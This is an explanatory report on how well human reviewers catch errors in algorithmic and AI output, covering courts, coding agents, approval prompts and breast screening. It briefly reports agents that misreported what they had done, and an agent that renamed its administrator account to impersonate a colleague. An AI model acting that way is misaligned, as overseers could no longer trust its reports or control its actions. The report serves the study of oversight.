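A requirement for human review before a decision does not necessarily give people a way to appeal, and may make appealing harder. In Poland, unemployed people could not challenge their profile or demand that someone reconsider it, although a counsellor had approved every profile. In Catalonia, appealing against a prisoner's RisCanvi rating would be very difficult, because judges treat the prison administration as the decision-maker and the algorithm only as information. Alejandro Huergo, a law professor, told AlgorithmWatch that Article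 22 of the GDPR, which protects people against automated decisions, "has a big hole for these cases". Because staff confirm the rating, it is harder for a prisoner to invoke that protection. The later SCHUFA ruling narrowed this gap for credit scores that lenders rely on heavily, but prisons are a very different setting.

People also need to know about a rating before they can appeal it. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, a critical audit of RisCanvi, found that prisoners did not know their risk rating and lacked the legal support to challenge it. The tool's developer told Euronews (2024) that the audit relied on data from 2015 and that the algorithm had changed substantially since then. This is a fair objection to Eticas' findings on accuracy, but improving the algorithm would not by itself ensure that prisoners know their rating or have legal support.

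In Poland, pressure from outside the job centres ended profiling. The digital rights group Panoptykon went to court for the scoring rules after the ministry refused to disclose them. The state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The Human Rights Commissioner then took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the program could use. The government moved to abolish the system by December 2019. The counsellors had approved profiles one at a time for four years, with no comparable way to object to the program as a whole.

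### Making the agency prove its case first

Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before a government agency used an algorithm in important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the proposed form of review works. Without that evidence, it could not use the algorithm, even if it promised to hire more reviewers. The agency would then have to publish its justification and obtain approval through a democratic public process.

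In Detroit, this would rightly have made police leaders and suppliers defend a system with a very high error rate before an investigator saw a match. It would also have forced the Polish ministry to reveal its scoring rules at the start. And it would give agencies a reason, as few review duties do, to measure detection and false correction rates.

The proposal has drawbacks. Good evidence about how staff use a tool may require a trial in the office where they will use it, so an agency would need limited permission to experiment before it could apply for full approval. Small agencies might struggle to pay for such a trial. Voters and councillors may also approve an inaccurate tool because it is cheap or looks tough on crime.

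Prior approval would probably not have caught the fault in Allegheny, because the queries failed when the tool was running on live data. Even with a well-tested model, a sound review procedure and the public's consent, an agency's staff would still have seen wrong scores. Automatic checks on the incoming data might have exposed the zeros sooner. Until someone found them, children whose scores were too low depended on hotline workers who listened to the call and looked at the records for themselves.

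## Can reviewers catch errors in AI-written text, code and agents' actions?

The hotline workers in Allegheny County could check a single score against a set of records. A lawyer who reviews an AI-drafted brief has to check dozens of claims, all written in the same fluent prose, and has no single correct brief to compare it with. A thorough check can take nearly as long as writing the brief.

The number of claims in a document also affects how likely it is to contain an error. Suppose a brief cites 60 cases, and the AI gets each citation right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others. About 70 per cent of such briefs will contain at least one bad citation. If a reviewer catches 90 per cent of the bad citations, about 11 per cent of briefs will still contain at least one. Only 2 in every 1,000 citations will then be wrong, but a set of ten briefs will probably include at least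 one with a bad citation.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers had a duty to check their citations long before generative AI. American federal courts expect them to confirm that the authorities they cite exist and to read them, and Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets judges punish lawyers who don't.

The first well-known failure involving AI was *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which lawyers cited decisions that did not exist. In June 2023, the judge attached one of the fakes to his opinion as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then imported the fake decision's full text and took a few days to remove it, so a lawyer who looked it up during that time might have found it.

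In a later New York case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, 14 of the 60 cases in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the court demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation. The judge entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026, and in October ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

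A second lawyer cannot catch errors in a brief that arrives too late to check. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-invented authorities but sanctioned only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute.

### What the record of fake citations can show

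The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, which held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

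The fall may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin may still find more decisions from the latest quarters. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin seems to have found more than 200 of the older decisions after that.

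People without a lawyer account for about 60 per cent of the American cases. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers on 12 October 2026, of which 207 dated from 2025 and 361 from 2026. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587. The median sum recorded is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000, although some of these sums are awards of legal fees rather than penalties. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), lists confirmed and suspected cases up to September.

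None of these figures is a detection rate, because the database includes only errors that reached a court, in filings by lawyers or by people without one, and that the court then wrote about. Charlotin states on the database's web page that it does not track the wider universe of fake citations. Suppose AI tools put invented cases into 10,000 draft filings, and lawyers catch the problem in 95 per cent of them. The other 500 reach a court, and 300 lead to a decision that enters the database. If only 1,000 drafts contained invented cases and lawyers caught the problem in half, 500 would still reach a court and 300 could still enter the database.

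A fall in the count is just as ambiguous. It could mean that AI tools invent fewer cases, that people check more before filing, or that judges have stopped writing about the problem. These explanations are hard to tell apart because about four-fifths of the database's American entries involving lawyers don't identify the AI tool. But hundreds of errors a year still get through despite a duty to check that is backed by sanctions, and a quick search would have exposed many of them.

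Some errors in AI-written court filings take longer to find than others. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53 per cent were invented cases, 26 per cent were misdescriptions of real ones and 20 per cent were false quotations. Searching for a case by name can show that it does not exist, but a reviewer has to open a real decision to check that the brief describes it correctly. If a search takes one minute and reading the relevant passage takes ten, then for 60 citations the searches take one hour and the reading takes ten. A lawyer who used AI to save a day's work has an obvious reason to do only the searches. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify both that their authorities exist and that they have cited them accurately, which seems to call for more than a search.

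### Checking answers to hard questions

Experiments can measure error detection because the researchers know the right answers. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments that used difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The AI was right on three questions out of four, and the participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 online participants each answered four questions alone, discussed them with an AI and then answered again. The models were 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to the paper. Participants were right about 55 per cent of the time before the conversation and 71 per cent afterwards, but the AI alone was right 75 per cent of the time.

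The published counts allow a rough estimate of the two rates behind this result. Participants ended up with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the AI had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly, a detection rate of 37.5 per cent. They ended up with the wrong answer on about 18 per cent of the questions it had got right. The AI had got three times as many questions right as wrong, so participants lost more right answers than they gained.

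Even the 37.5 per cent figure slightly overstates how well participants did. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the AI switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40 others, participants got the AI to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or did both.

Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. Their overall accuracy was not reliably higher (73 per cent, against 69 per cent for the others), but they did better on the questions the AI had got wrong. The argument for the other answer may have given them specific points to test that a fluent one-sided argument would not. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it should be repeated.

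In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had much more time, each working through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of AI-written research questions intended to help them test the answer. Those with the list were right 73 per cent of the time and those without it 74 per cent. Experts who looked at the lists thought only about 40 per cent of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

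Anyone who accepted every AI answer unread would have scored 75 per cent. A separate group of ten people, who did their own research without seeing any AI answers, averaged 73 per cent, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the results give no sign that 20 minutes of checking produced better answers than trusting the AI or working without it.

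Researching the AI's claims also made people more confident in its answer, even when the answer was wrong. The paper suggests that people took each confirmed claim as support for the conclusion. Suppose an explanation contains ten claims, one of which is false and decides the outcome. A reviewer who checks three at random will miss the false one 70 per cent of the time, and will then have three confirmed claims that seem to support the wrong answer.

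These models are now old. A newer one would probably get more of the questions right, leaving reviewers fewer errors to find and more right answers they could mistakenly change. Its answers might also contain fewer contradictions, which were among the most useful clues in the first experiment.

### Code that passes its tests

Code should be easier to check than a legal argument, because a reviewer can run it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. The researchers planted the defects and did not name the model behind the agent.

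In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic checks that participants had to run before handing in their work. In the remaining two, it had a "silent" defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants knew from the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, so passing them did not guarantee correct code.

Participants repaired the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, a detection rate of 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they failed as when they succeeded.

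Most of them had made some effort to check. The table shows what happened in the 43 failures.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added generic checks, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that was not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |

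In one task, the agent wrote code to calculate what each club member owed, but the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example could not expose this error, and neither could a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance, but to choose that test, they first had to think about how refunds might go wrong.

Some participants left that thinking to the agent by asking it to check its own code or write the tests. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover. Otherwise, an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may repeat the mistake in its tests.

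Beginners repaired 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents did not help. Detection rose from 28 per cent in the first three tasks to 51 per cent in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the last three tasks, but more of those checks could reveal the defect, and participants interpreted the results better. Practice could account for some of the improvement, because there was no comparison group that didn't see how its solutions performed.

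The 39 per cent figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants repaired one defect 75 per cent of the time and another 8 per cent of the time. The agent's first attempt was also wrong in four of the six tasks, and participants had little at stake. One said in an interview that the tasks felt too unimportant to be worth much effort.

### Reviewing code at work

Reviewers in a software team have far more code to review than the participants did. If an agent doubles the number of changes and the team spends the same hours on review, each change gets half the time. In the experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time was spent repairing the defect, so the difference does not show that five more minutes would have exposed the defects they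 missed.

Dissanayake and colleagues cite 2026 research that suggests two further difficulties. Fan and colleagues studied AI coding assistants and linked repeated checking to mental load and fatigue. Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found failures in which an agent misunderstood what the developer wanted or misreported what it had done. A reviewer who starts from the agent's summary may then be checking the code against a false description.

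A company cannot work out from these findings what share of defects its own reviewers catch. It could trace later bugs back to changes its reviewers had approved, but it would count only the bugs that someone found, much as the citation database counts only fake cases that came to a judge's attention.

Some developers have a second AI system review the first one's work. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) tested this with systems from different companies. In a pilot of 20 rounds of development work, the reviewing system raised a significant issue in eight. With so few rounds, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 64 per cent. This rate doesn't measure the share of defects the reviewer caught, because the total number of defects in the code is unknown.

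Xu and Chen also describe two faults, found outside the pilot, in the software that handled the reviews. It counted a review as successful when the reviewing system had received only part of the material, and as complete when the reviewing program had ended with an error. A manager reading those records would have believed that a review had taken place. The *Flycatcher* lawyer could also truthfully say that his brief had been through three reviews.

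### How approval prompts work

Agents can also run commands, send messages and change files, so a mistake may do harm before anyone reads the result. Many agents therefore need the user's permission for some actions. The model proposes an action, and the software around it checks the proposal against a set of rules, which might allow reading a file automatically but require approval to delete one. If the action needs approval, the software pauses and shows it to the user, who can approve it, refuse it or, in many products, allow all similar actions from then on. The software then carries out the action or reports the refusal to the model, and the model generates its next step.

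An approval prompt shows the user an action, but whether the action is right often depends on the agent's plan. Deleting a folder of old test results is harmless if the agent has chosen the right folder. To check that, the user may have to open the folder and retrace the agent's earlier steps, which takes much longer than clicking "approve".

Developers can automatically count how often users approve an agent's actions, but like an override rate, this count doesn't show whether users catch errors. A refusal may stop a harmful action, or the user may have changed their mind or preferred another method. The count also omits actions that users allowed in advance, because these produce no prompt. To measure error detection, someone would have to examine a sample of actions, including those that ran without a prompt, and judge which ones a careful user would have stopped.

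### Approving each action or watching and interrupting

A user can instead let the agent run, watch what it does and interrupt when something looks wrong. The user is then in the same position as the Royal Majesty's officers, because each action goes ahead unless the user steps in. Approving each action is closer to a clerk's job, and the user may start to click "approve" out of habit.

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment. Some described approving commands without examining them, and one described scrolling through YouTube while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked in the background.

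*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

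The agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two, renaming the account and sending the message, changed anything outside the agent. A user who had to approve every action would have faced 98 prompts, while one who had to approve only outside changes would have faced two. The first of those two would have given the user a chance to prevent the most harmful step. Someone watching for signs of trouble would probably have noticed the prolonged waiting and stopped the run, but by then the agent would already have given the account the wrong name.

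Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. They found that the typical error entered about 18 per cent of the way through a run but had no visible effect until much later, which puts a reviewer who waits for something to look wrong at a disadvantage. Approving each action in advance may not catch these errors either, because most were poor decisions or made-up facts about the task, and an action based on a made-up fact can look reasonable in an approval prompt.

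In 72 per cent of the failed runs, the agents received evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88 per cent of those runs, no agent acted on it. A person who read the same evidence could in principle have stepped in, but the study included no human overseers, so it cannot show how many would have noticed. The study also looked only at failed runs. Successful runs may also contain apparent contradictions, and a person who interrupted at every one might stop a lot of good work. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read and labelled the runs, so the percentages depend partly on its judgement.

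Interrupting also helps less when the harm has already happened, because some actions can't be undone, such as sending a message that someone has already read. By the same analysis, returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. A user who stops a run may therefore have to correct the agent's instructions as well as undo its work.

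## Which ways of organising review catch more errors?

An organisation that must provide human review can still decide how it trains reviewers, what they see first, which cases they get and how long they have for each. Researchers have tested one of these choices in a trial with more than 100,000 patients, but others only in small workshops.

### Planting errors in live work

People who supervise a good AI system get little practice at spotting its mistakes, but training can give them some. In the spacecraft experiment, people checked more after they had seen the aid fail, which is a reason to train reviewers on real faults instead of just warning them. A benefits office could build exercises from its own past mistakes, especially those its reviewers let through. The effect may fade, however, once reviewers return to a system that seems to get everything right.

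Guns and bombs rarely turn up in luggage, so airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray picture of one to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the threat was artificial, or that they missed it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that many countries require the technique. It makes threats appear more often, which should help because people miss more targets when targets are rare. It also gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get.

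Planted errors can measure the detection rate as well. An office that slips wrong recommendations into its reviewers' queue knows which ones they should correct, so the share they do correct is an estimate of *h*. With *n* planted errors, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

±1.96 × √(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*)

If reviewers correct 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated correction rate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 90. If they correct 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 61 and 79 per cent. Estimating the rate to within 5 points takes about 320 planted errors. A hundred planted errors are enough to tell a good arrangement from a bad one, and reviewing them takes about 17 hours at ten minutes a case. To find 100 natural errors in the work of a system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, someone would have to establish the right answer in about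 10,000 cases.

Measuring individual reviewers takes more planted errors, and an office with ten reviewers would need 1,000 to measure each of them as precisely. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling enough results for statistical analysis and using a large library of images that represent the threats screeners need to find. At one European airport, about 100 planted images per screener gave a reasonably reliable score if the images were hard enough, and the scores predicted how well screeners did in covert tests.

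To measure false corrections, the office also needs cases where it knows the AI is right, because planted errors do not measure them. It needs many such cases because the false correction rate, *f*, is usually small. If reviewers wrongly changed 1 per cent of a thousand such cases, the true rate would probably lie between about 0.4 and 1.6 per cent. With an accurate AI, a difference of that size can determine whether review adds or removes errors overall.

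Planted errors also have to look real. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners rated a sample of projected images and judged that 34 per cent had visible artefacts, showed an unrealistic scenario, or both. If screeners caught 90 per cent of these flawed images and 70 per cent of the realistic ones, they would score 77 per cent but miss 30 per cent of real threats. An office can reduce this problem by copying the AI's own mistakes, but it would have to collect new ones whenever the supplier updates the system. It must also make sure that no planted refusal reaches an applicant.

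### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who record their own answer first cannot simply adopt the AI's, and they can recheck any case where the two answers differ. In a 2022 experiment, Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Recording an opinion did not make them slower.

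An independent first judgement can therefore raise both the detection rate and the false correction rate. False corrections were a problem in some of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, where doctors stuck to a wrong first opinion. The method suits reviewers who are at least as good as the AI, or who have information it lacks.

In another arrangement, the AI assesses cases separately and can refer them for further human review. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high enough AI risk score sent the case to a consensus meeting, even when both radiologists had passed it. This worked better than ordinary double reading. In the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer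 screening*, using AI as an additional reader found more cancers but raised workload by 6 per cent and the recall rate by 11.3 per cent.

Software can also combine a reviewer's judgement with the AI's. In the fact-checking experiments, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best answer from each participant's probability estimate and the AI's. This answer would have been right 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 73.3 per cent for the participants' own decisions. The participants had already seen the AI's estimate, so their judgements were not independent, but the result suggests that people are better at contributing evidence than at deciding how much weight to give it. Hiding the AI's estimate entirely reduced participants' accuracy from 72.3 to 68.9 per cent.

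The main drawback of a first judgement is usually the time it takes, despite the radiologists' experience. If judging a benefits case from scratch takes eight minutes and reviewing a recommendation takes three, 1,000 cases take 133 hours with first judgements and 50 without. Requiring a first judgement on a random fifth of cases would take about 67 hours in total.

It would also preserve some practice at working unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites a study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of unassisted colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have caused the fall.

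### Making reviewers slow down

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accepted AI advice, such as requiring them to wait or to make their own decision first. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an organisation that chooses its review screen by staff preference could easily pick a less effective one.

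Highlighting doubtful passages is a gentler way to slow people down. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes an experiment by Accenture and MIT in which 140 Accenture research staff used ChatGPT output to write two executive summaries. One group saw correct passages, possible errors and omissions highlighted, another saw only possible errors and omissions highlighted, and a third saw no highlighting. Full highlighting helped people find errors and omissions but made the task take longer. Chakraborty thought highlighting only errors and omissions struck the best balance between accuracy and speed.

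This is weak evidence, because Chakraborty is an Accenture executive and gives no figures for the errors found or the time added. The highlighting tool was also hypothetical, and a real one would miss some errors. Suppose reviewers find 50 per cent of errors without highlighting. With it, they find 90 per cent of those in highlighted passages but only 30 per cent of those elsewhere, because they stop reading the rest carefully. Highlighting then helps only if it covers more than a third of the errors. Mammography readers had this problem with the cancers that their software left unmarked.

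Slowing down also helps only when people know enough to spot the error. According to Sánchez, gaps in knowledge contribute to wrong diagnoses about as much as biased thinking does, and training aimed only at bias has had inconsistent results. A compulsory pause will not help a caseworker who doesn't know the rule that the AI misapplied.

### Showing confidence and giving reasons

In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested a confidence display with 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator. A neural-network aid helped the pilots deal with ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, which doesn't show which piece of advice to doubt. The rest saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence. The pilots with the display had fewer ice-related stalls, were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and judged the aid's accuracy better.

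The display of the AI's probability can be simple. Agarwal and colleagues compared showing the exact figure with showing one of only three values, roughly equivalent to "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true". People were right 72.3 per cent of the time with the exact figure and 72.5 per cent with the simpler version, so the extra detail made no measurable difference.

Either version needs calibrated confidence: of the statements the AI rates as 90 per cent likely, nine in ten should be true. Agarwal and colleagues achieved this by sorting the AI's raw scores into 200 groups and calculating the share of true statements in each, using a database of about 42,000 statements. An office that knows the right answers to only a few hundred cases could make only a much cruder correction. Even good calibration leaves some errors among the confident answers, which reviewers will spend the least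 time checking.

Explanations have had less consistent results. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments in 2024 and found that neither explanations nor confidence displays made a clear difference to how well people and AI performed together. In a 2025 experiment with 308 participants, Kim and colleagues found that explanations led people to rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

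An explanation seems to help when it gives the reviewer something to check. If an AI system refuses a benefit because the applicant earns £2,400 a month, the official can check the payslip, though this takes time. If the explanation is that "the overall financial profile indicates ineligibility", the official can only judge whether it sounds plausible.

People may also fail to accept right answers even when they are given good reasons. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent.

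### Sending people only some of the cases

Reviewers spend some of their limited time on cases where they are more likely to introduce an error than to correct one. Selective review lets the AI decide those cases and sends people the rest. In the fact-checking experiments, Agarwal and colleagues gave people only the statements that the AI rated between 33 and 69 per cent likely to be true. The combined decisions were right 74.9 per cent of the time, 2.6 percentage points more often than when people decided every statement with the AI's help. Selective review also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20.

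The benefit shrinks as the AI improves. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Agarwal and colleagues predict that the best policy would still send people about 14 per cent of the statements but beat full automation by less than half a percentage point. An organisation might reasonably decide that this gain isn't worth the cost of employing reviewers, unless it has other reasons to keep them.

The best evidence on selective review comes from breast screening. In Germany and many other countries, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, and difficult cases may go to a consensus meeting. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a radiologist may read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal. A second reading of an obviously normal image rarely adds much.

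MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary double reading or screening with AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, with the AI's findings to help them. The table combines results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with the detection and workload figures that Sánchez reports from an earlier analysis of the trial.

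| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44% lower | Baseline |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one. They are the trial's closest measure of missed errors. The trial established that the rate of interval cancers was not substantially worse with AI, even though radiologists did much less reading. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* credits AI with a 12 per cent reduction in later diagnoses, but a difference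 of this size could be due to chance.

AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found within two years without AI. Finding them early may have helped some women, but others may have received treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed them. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure this or deaths from breast cancer.

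MASAI also changed both the number of readers and the help they received, so the improvement may have come from the AI's findings rather than from the selection of cases. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that the researchers are now running the AI on the control group's images to learn more about how it affects radiologists.

### Why the screening results may not transfer

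In the MASAI trial, at least one specialist still read every mammogram. A benefits office normally has one official per case, so removing a reader from the low-risk cases would leave nobody to review them. The radiologists could judge the image for themselves, whereas an official may have only the data that the computer used. Since the trial compared AI-supported reading with reading by two experts, it did not measure how much the remaining radiologists improved on the AI alone.

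A Spanish trial, AITIC, came closer to what such an office would do. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* explains that the AI automatically labelled low-risk examinations normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. cancer.fr (2026) reports that the radiologists' workload was 63.6 per cent lower than with ordinary reading and that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. But recalls rose by 14.8 per cent, above the limit the researchers had set. The trial applied both methods to the same women instead of randomising them, so it could not compare interval cancers between groups.

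Selection also fails when the AI is confidently wrong. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the version used in MASAI on past Norwegian mammograms. That version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45 per cent of interval cancers. MASAI's rule would have sent the other 55 per cent to a single reader, and under a rule like AITIC's, some of them might have had no human reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, but did no better on interval cancers. Having people review a random sample of the low-risk cases would at least give an organisation a chance to discover such misses.

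*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which covers work published up to 2025, warns that the increase in detection came from one randomised trial of one AI system in one country. It recommends testing any system locally before use. It also reports that the accuracy of AI alone varied widely between studies, and that neither the studies' design nor their date could explain the variation.

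The time saved may also differ in other kinds of work. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, reading a screening mammogram takes only 30 to 60 seconds, so halving the number of readings has a low to moderate effect on the total workload of Norwegian radiologists. A caseworker who spends half an hour on each file would save much more time, which makes selective review more tempting in casework, where there is less evidence that it is safe.

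### Time, caseload and authority

None of these designs will work if reviewers lack the time or energy to check. The EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on airport security, describes a study that measured this change using projected threats. When workload was high, the detection rate fell by 2 per cent in the first ten minutes and faster after that. This supports rotating screeners between tasks, but a caseworker reading varied files may tire at a different rate.

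In four workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. Some also liked to focus on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is probably a poor way to find errors.

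Faas and colleagues used these discussions and earlier research on job design to develop twelve recommendations for review software. The recommendations are meant to give reviewers a clear role, an understanding of what the AI can do, a meaningful contribution to make and contact with colleagues. In the workshops, the researchers recorded what reviewers said they needed, but did not test whether meeting those needs would help them find more errors.

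The oversight framework by Gaube and colleagues is also a proposal. Under it, an organisation would write down who oversees the system, how much time they have, what they can change and whom they should tell about a problem. Doing so could reveal that reviewers have too little time, but an organisation could complete the document perfectly and its reviewers could still miss many errors.

The evidence on reviewers' authority is mostly indirect. Allegheny's hotline workers overruled their tool far more often than Polish counsellors overruled theirs, but the two groups differed in too many other ways to attribute the gap to authority alone.

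Feedback has had mixed results in experiments. The programmers who reviewed an AI agent's code improved after they saw how their earlier solutions had performed. In the fact-checking experiments, participants saw the right answer after every statement but remained overconfident. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29 per cent were true. Thirty statements on unrelated subjects may have been too few, or too varied, to teach them much about their own judgement.

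An office could use planted errors to test how working conditions affect error detection. For example, it could randomly give half of its reviewers six minutes per case and the other half twelve, and plant the same errors in both queues. If the extra time raised the detection rate from 60 to 75 per cent, the office would need about 150 planted errors in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. It would need more if a few unusually good or bad reviewers handled a large share of the cases.
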